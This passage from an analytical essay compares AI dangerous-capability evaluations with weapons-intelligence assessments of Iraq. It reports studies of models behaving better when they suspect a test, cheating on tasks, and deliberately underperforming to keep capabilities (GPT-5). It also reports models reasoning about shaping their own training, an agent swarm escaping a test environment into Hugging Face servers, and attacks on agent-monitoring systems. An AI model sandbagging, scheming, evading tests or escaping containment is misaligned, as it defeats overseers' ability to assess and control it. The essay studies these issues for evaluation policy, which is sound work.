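Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify these when the concern is human misuse, because experts can study what an attacker would need. They see no way to do so at present when the concern is a model acting on its own, because the model might find a route to harm that no human had considered, or deliberately do badly on the tests.

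Developers also use today's tests to predict when future models will become dangerous. This requires assuming that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for someone to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption either.

Publishing the assumptions would take little effort and would let readers see which ones a "safe" verdict depends on. The second part of the proposal is much more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart want development of a high-risk system to stop if its developer cannot justify the assumptions. Since they think many assumptions cannot be justified today, this could halt a great deal of work without any evidence that a particular model is dangerous. That would be reasonable only if even a small chance of disaster outweighed the losses from stopping.

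### One finding rewritten

A percentage in a test result does not measure the likelihood of harm. Lohn cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. The simulations resembled the two-sided rivalry of about 1958 to 1962, and nobody knows how far leaders in a real crisis would follow a model's advice. Under Directive 203, an analyst would have to keep the 95 percent figure separate from any judgment about war.

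Anthropic's 2025 finding that it could not rule out dangerous help from Claude Opus 4 is a better candidate for rewriting, because the company published much of its evidence. The part on biological weapons might read as follows in the form the directive requires. The test results are real, the assumptions are inferred from the tests, and the likelihood and level of confidence are invented because Anthropic gave neither.

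> Without its safeguards, Claude Opus 4 is unlikely (20 to 45 percent) to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological weapon. Confidence in this judgment is low because the main trial graded written plans, not laboratory work, and had only eight to ten people in each group. People who used the model scored 63 percent for their plans, compared with 25 percent for people who had only the internet, but everyone made at least one critical error. Outside specialists found that the model substantially increased the risk at some steps but also made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. The judgment assumes that better plans lead to better laboratory work and that testers drew out the model's full ability. The likelihood is lower if the first assumption is wrong and higher if the second is wrong. Alternatively, the model may mainly supply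 knowledge that is easy to test, while the practical obstacles remain. Anthropic cleared an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but did not clear this one because the results of the planning trial were too close to the limit. A trial in which beginners carry out harmless laboratory procedures, with and without the model, could change this judgment considerably.

"Could not rule out" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. Either might justify an inexpensive filter, but a government deciding whether to keep the model off the market would want to know which it was. A reader of the rewritten version can also see whether each assumption raises or lowers the estimate, and which experiment to ask for.

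The range of 20 to 45 percent is still a judgment, and another careful assessor might choose 5 to 20 percent from the same results. Answering Lohn's extra questions would show how much of the range is guesswork. An assessor might give a weight of 0.1 to the evidence that the model provides significant help, 0.3 to the evidence that it does not, and 0.6 to what nobody knows. The probability would then be 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent, but the plausibility would be 0.1 + 0.6, or 70 percent. The rewritten finding also does not estimate the chance of an attack, which depends on how many people would try.

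## Where the comparison with weapons intelligence breaks down

Analysts in 2002 could not run experiments on Iraq's weapons programs, whereas AI evaluators can test a model directly, as often as they like. This and several other differences make some lessons of the weapons cases less useful for AI.

### Evaluators can repeat a test

Unlike an analyst trying to tell from a satellite photograph whether a tanker carried nerve agent, an AI evaluator can repeat the observation. An evaluator who doubts a score can rerun the test with different wording, a larger budget or the safeguards switched off. The lesson of 1991, that finding nothing means little when few people have been able to look, therefore applies less to an evaluator with full access.

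However, outside evaluators rarely have full access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often have only "black-box" access, which lets them send a model requests and read its answers. They also receive little technical information and have only days to work. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. "White-box" access would also let evaluators examine the calculations inside a model and train it further, which can reveal abilities that its ordinary answers do not. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access and time would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, partly because evaluators could fix faulty tests and run them again.

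Inspectors with full access to a building can search every room, but nobody can try every possible request to an AI model, even with full access to it. METR (2024) warned that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might bring out of a model.

### Many users instead of one owner

Iraq's aluminum tubes had one owner with one purpose, and knowing that they "could be used" in centrifuges did little to establish what that purpose was. A widely available AI model has so many users that a few will probably intend harm, so the warning against inferring intention from capability matters less when the concern is misuse. Evaluators still have to show that the capability is real and that it would help those few users.

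How many people can use a model's dangerous capabilities depends on its safeguards. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but anyone can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3. Two models with similar abilities can evidently pose very different dangers, so an assessment of capability alone omits much of what an official needs to know.

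### Estimates that expire

AI capabilities can change much faster than Iraq's weapons program, which needed years to build an enrichment plant. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack programs on its own from start to finish. By September, Fasano and colleagues had reported strong capabilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor and that Z.ai credited its gains to further training.

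The case for waiting for better evidence is weaker for AI than it was for Iraq's weapons programs. Those programs changed slowly, so officials would have learned about them from a few more months of inspections. An AI developer may replace a model before a six-month laboratory trial of it ends. The trial would still be useful if it showed how test scores relate to what people can do in a laboratory, since that relationship may hold for the next model too.

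An all-clear also needs a date and a description of what the evaluators tested. UK AISI proposes testing again when a developer connects a model to new tools, such as web search, or when outside advances let users get more from it. Weapons analysts should have updated their estimates too, but a satellite photograph of an unfinished factory did not go out of date the way an AI evaluation can when someone writes a better prompt for the same model.

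### Who employs the assessor and who grants access

The analysts of 2002 most feared missing an Iraqi weapon. An AI developer that tests its own product, by contrast, has a reason to prefer reassuring results, because a finding of danger can delay a release or make the product less useful. Readers who learned from Iraq to look for exaggerated danger should therefore look at least as hard for underestimated danger in a developer's results.

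Commercial pressure can favor alarm as well as reassurance. A company may gain attention by describing its model as dangerously powerful, or gain customers by describing a rival's that way. Companies also publish unwelcome judgments. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehavior from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. But Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's later decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. A few days before that decision, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company disagrees honestly or because it is convenient when the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides the result.

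Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release, but they work on the developer's terms. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, using remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Sato, a METR employee, said METR had removed some material from its public report on GPT-5, including long extracts of the model's reasoning. He wrote that none of the removals affected the conclusions and that such a review was reasonable for something "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR never meant to claim it had audited anything, which is a good reason not to treat these reports as audits.

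Some evaluators gained deeper access in 2026. METR lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. The outsiders found new weaknesses at both companies, and METR announced this. Like the UN inspectors who found Iraqi missiles that exceeded the permitted range, the outsiders showed that they could detect faults.

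Such access still depends on goodwill. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October the company fired three safety researchers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the firings may make employees elsewhere more guarded with evaluators, and the three researchers said they feared a similar chilling effect inside OpenAI.

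UN inspectors depended on Iraq's cooperation too, but the Security Council had ordered Iraq to let them in. The nearest equivalent for AI is a European Union code of practice that requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what this means in practice. They propose black-box access for minor updates, and white-box access with comprehensive information when a decision to release a model depends on the results. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes the simpler rule that outside evaluators get the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it.

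Developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and other measures from established industries. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret. A developer that saw the questions could train its model on them, much as Iraq could move equipment when it knew where inspectors were going.

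### A check that may never come

Critics eventually learned which intelligence estimates about Libya, Syria and Iraq were right, so they could examine which analytic habits were associated with accuracy. Evaluators of a safeguarded AI model may never find out whether their judgment was right, since a lack of attacks may only mean that the safeguards worked. They will therefore find it much harder to learn from their past judgments about biological weapons.

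Evaluators can learn more about how models behave on their own. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, investigators could examine what the agents had done. Evaluators can also check smaller predictions, such as the result of a laboratory trial with harmless organisms.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested resembles a government that empties a factory before an inspection. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness." Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that it rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, describes a Singapore laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.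 Anthropic reported evaluation awareness in 43 percent of the transcripts in one set of tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

The percentages are not comparable. Some researchers count a model's written remarks about being tested, while Anthropic's 43 percent comes from examining the model's internal workings. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that the ranking of models can change depending on which model wrote the ordinary conversations used for comparison. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

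It matters more whether suspicion of being tested changes what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this effect for Claude Mythos 5.2. Three other sources offer some evidence. Apollo Research describes experiments in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes telling two Claude models that their task was part of a benchmark, but calls this quick study very tentative. *SayDo* (2026) reports on models that controlled simulated robots.

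| Model and behavior | Less reason to suspect a test, or no sign of suspicion | More reason to suspect a test, or signs of suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions (researchers removed its remarks about testing) | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| o3, covert actions (researchers inserted such remarks) | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, cheating on a task | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, cheating on the same task | 34% | 7% |
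| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, unsafe robot actions | 39% | 24% |

In every row the model behaved better when it had more reason to suspect a test or showed signs of suspicion, though the change for Fable 5.1 was small. The last row is weaker evidence because nobody controlled what the model suspected, and an obviously dangerous request might have made it both suspicious and careful. *SayDo* also found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then guessed that it was expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. OpenAI describes the same kind of mistake, in which a model recognizes a safety test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience.

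Some models also reason about their own training. While reviewing ordinary tests for Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions would shape future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). For example, it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. A model with harmful goals could use such reasoning to behave well until its training ended, but GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports similarly well-meant motives in other recent cases.

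The comparison with denial and deception is weak when it comes to intent. Iraqi officials knew what they were hiding and gave orders to hide it. A model may behave better in a test only because it learned in training that caution is rewarded in tests, without any plan to conceal anything. Its test results would still make it look safer than it is in use. But an evaluator who suspects a plan will search for the hidden goal, while one who suspects a learned habit will try to make the tests more realistic.

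An AI model can also hide its capabilities deliberately, much as a state hides a weapons plant. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

Apollo Research therefore tells evaluators with only black-box access to assume that awareness "is always present and that it materially affects the results". This assumption is sensible for designing tests, but as a belief about a particular model it can become as impossible to disprove as the claim that Iraq was hiding its weapons. An evaluator might take bad behavior as proof that the model is dangerous and good behavior as proof that it is hiding the danger. As with Iraq, if a clean result was likely whether or not the model is dangerous, it is no reason to raise the estimate of danger.

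Unlike weapons analysts, AI evaluators can change what a model believes about its situation. Editing o3's reasoning was one way to do this. Anthropic has also suppressed internal patterns linked to test awareness in two models, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehavior. To take invented figures, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is hiding harmful behavior, and that removing the model's suspicion that it is being tested would make 70 percent of hiding models behave worse, but only 10 percent of the others. The probability that the model is hiding harmful behavior then rises to 64 percent if it behaves worse and falls to 8 percent if it does not.

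An evaluator who still insists after the second result that the model is hiding something should have to name an experiment that could change their mind. Evaluators should also interpret the first result carefully, since tampering with a model's internal workings might worsen its behavior for unrelated reasons. They can check for this by suppressing a different pattern and comparing the effects. Outsiders can run such experiments only if developers give them more than black-box access.

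### The Iraq war in arguments about AI policy

Other writers have drawn different lessons for AI from Iraq. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, is mostly about politics. By its account, one faction of Republicans had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein since 1997 but did not dominate policy until the attacks of September 11, 2001 strengthened it, even though Iraq had not carried them out. A disaster involving AI might similarly empower people whose plans have little to do with what went wrong. For example, a terrorist's misuse of a model could strengthen those who mainly fear that AI will take over. They might then choose bad policies or carry them out badly.

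One reader of the essay applied the idea to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained an excellent model with relatively little computing power. Some people argued that this achievement made American controls on chip exports more important, but the reader thought the achievement had probably strengthened opponents of the controls by making existing policy look ineffective. Another reader objected that the essay had left out oil.

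The essay does not claim expertise and says little about how analysts judged the evidence. Its political argument would hold even if the analysts had been right, because a faction can exploit an accurate estimate as well as a false one. This limits what better AI evaluations can achieve. But the argument generalizes from one war and gives no way to predict which faction a given disaster would help.

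The essay also suggests that outsiders deferred too much to the administration, partly because much of its evidence was secret. This lesson applies directly to AI, where a reader who cannot see a developer's full results has to decide how far to trust the developer's summary. Outside review is useful largely because it reduces the need for that trust.

### Drug trials and aircraft safety

Some people prefer to compare AI evaluation with the testing of medicines or aircraft. A drug company generally must satisfy a regulator before selling a product, and it normally defines success before a trial begins. AI developers often do neither. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only if regulations require independent audits and action on worrying results, and that no such regulations exist. The second claim is now too strong, since a few jurisdictions have begun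 to require some safety practices by law, but Bengio and colleagues found that most company risk management was still voluntary.

Medicine also has a better parallel for test awareness than denial and deception. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may feel better because they expect to, without meaning to mislead anyone. Researchers therefore avoid telling them which treatment they are getting. An evaluator who makes a test look like ordinary use does much the same thing, without having to assume that the model is an enemy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) borrow another practice from clinical trials when they recommend a cautious, gradual rollout of AI products that may affect mental health.

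Trials are less useful for assessing the risk of rare disasters. If none of *n* participants suffers a harm, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people in which no one is harmed therefore rules out rates above about one in a thousand, but it can't rule out a danger that comes from one user in ten million.

Aircraft makers also have to guard against rare disasters. They test parts separately and work out how failures could combine, which requires understanding how the machine works. AI developers mostly lack that understanding of their models. Aviation's accident investigations would be easier to copy. In July 2026 METR outlined what outside investigators should ask after an AI agent misbehaves, what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

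Neither alternative deals well with an attacker who adapts, or with a danger that assessors can judge only from indirect evidence. The weapons cases are more useful there, because analysts had to decide what dual-use equipment implied about harm that had not happened. A clinical trial is a better model for measuring how much an AI system helps beginners with harmless laboratory work, though someone would still have to judge what the result implies about building a weapon.

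The comparison with weapons intelligence would be almost exact in one situation, where a government suspected a foreign laboratory of secretly training a dangerous model. The government would have no model to test, so it would have to rely on evidence such as chip purchases, power lines and defectors' accounts.
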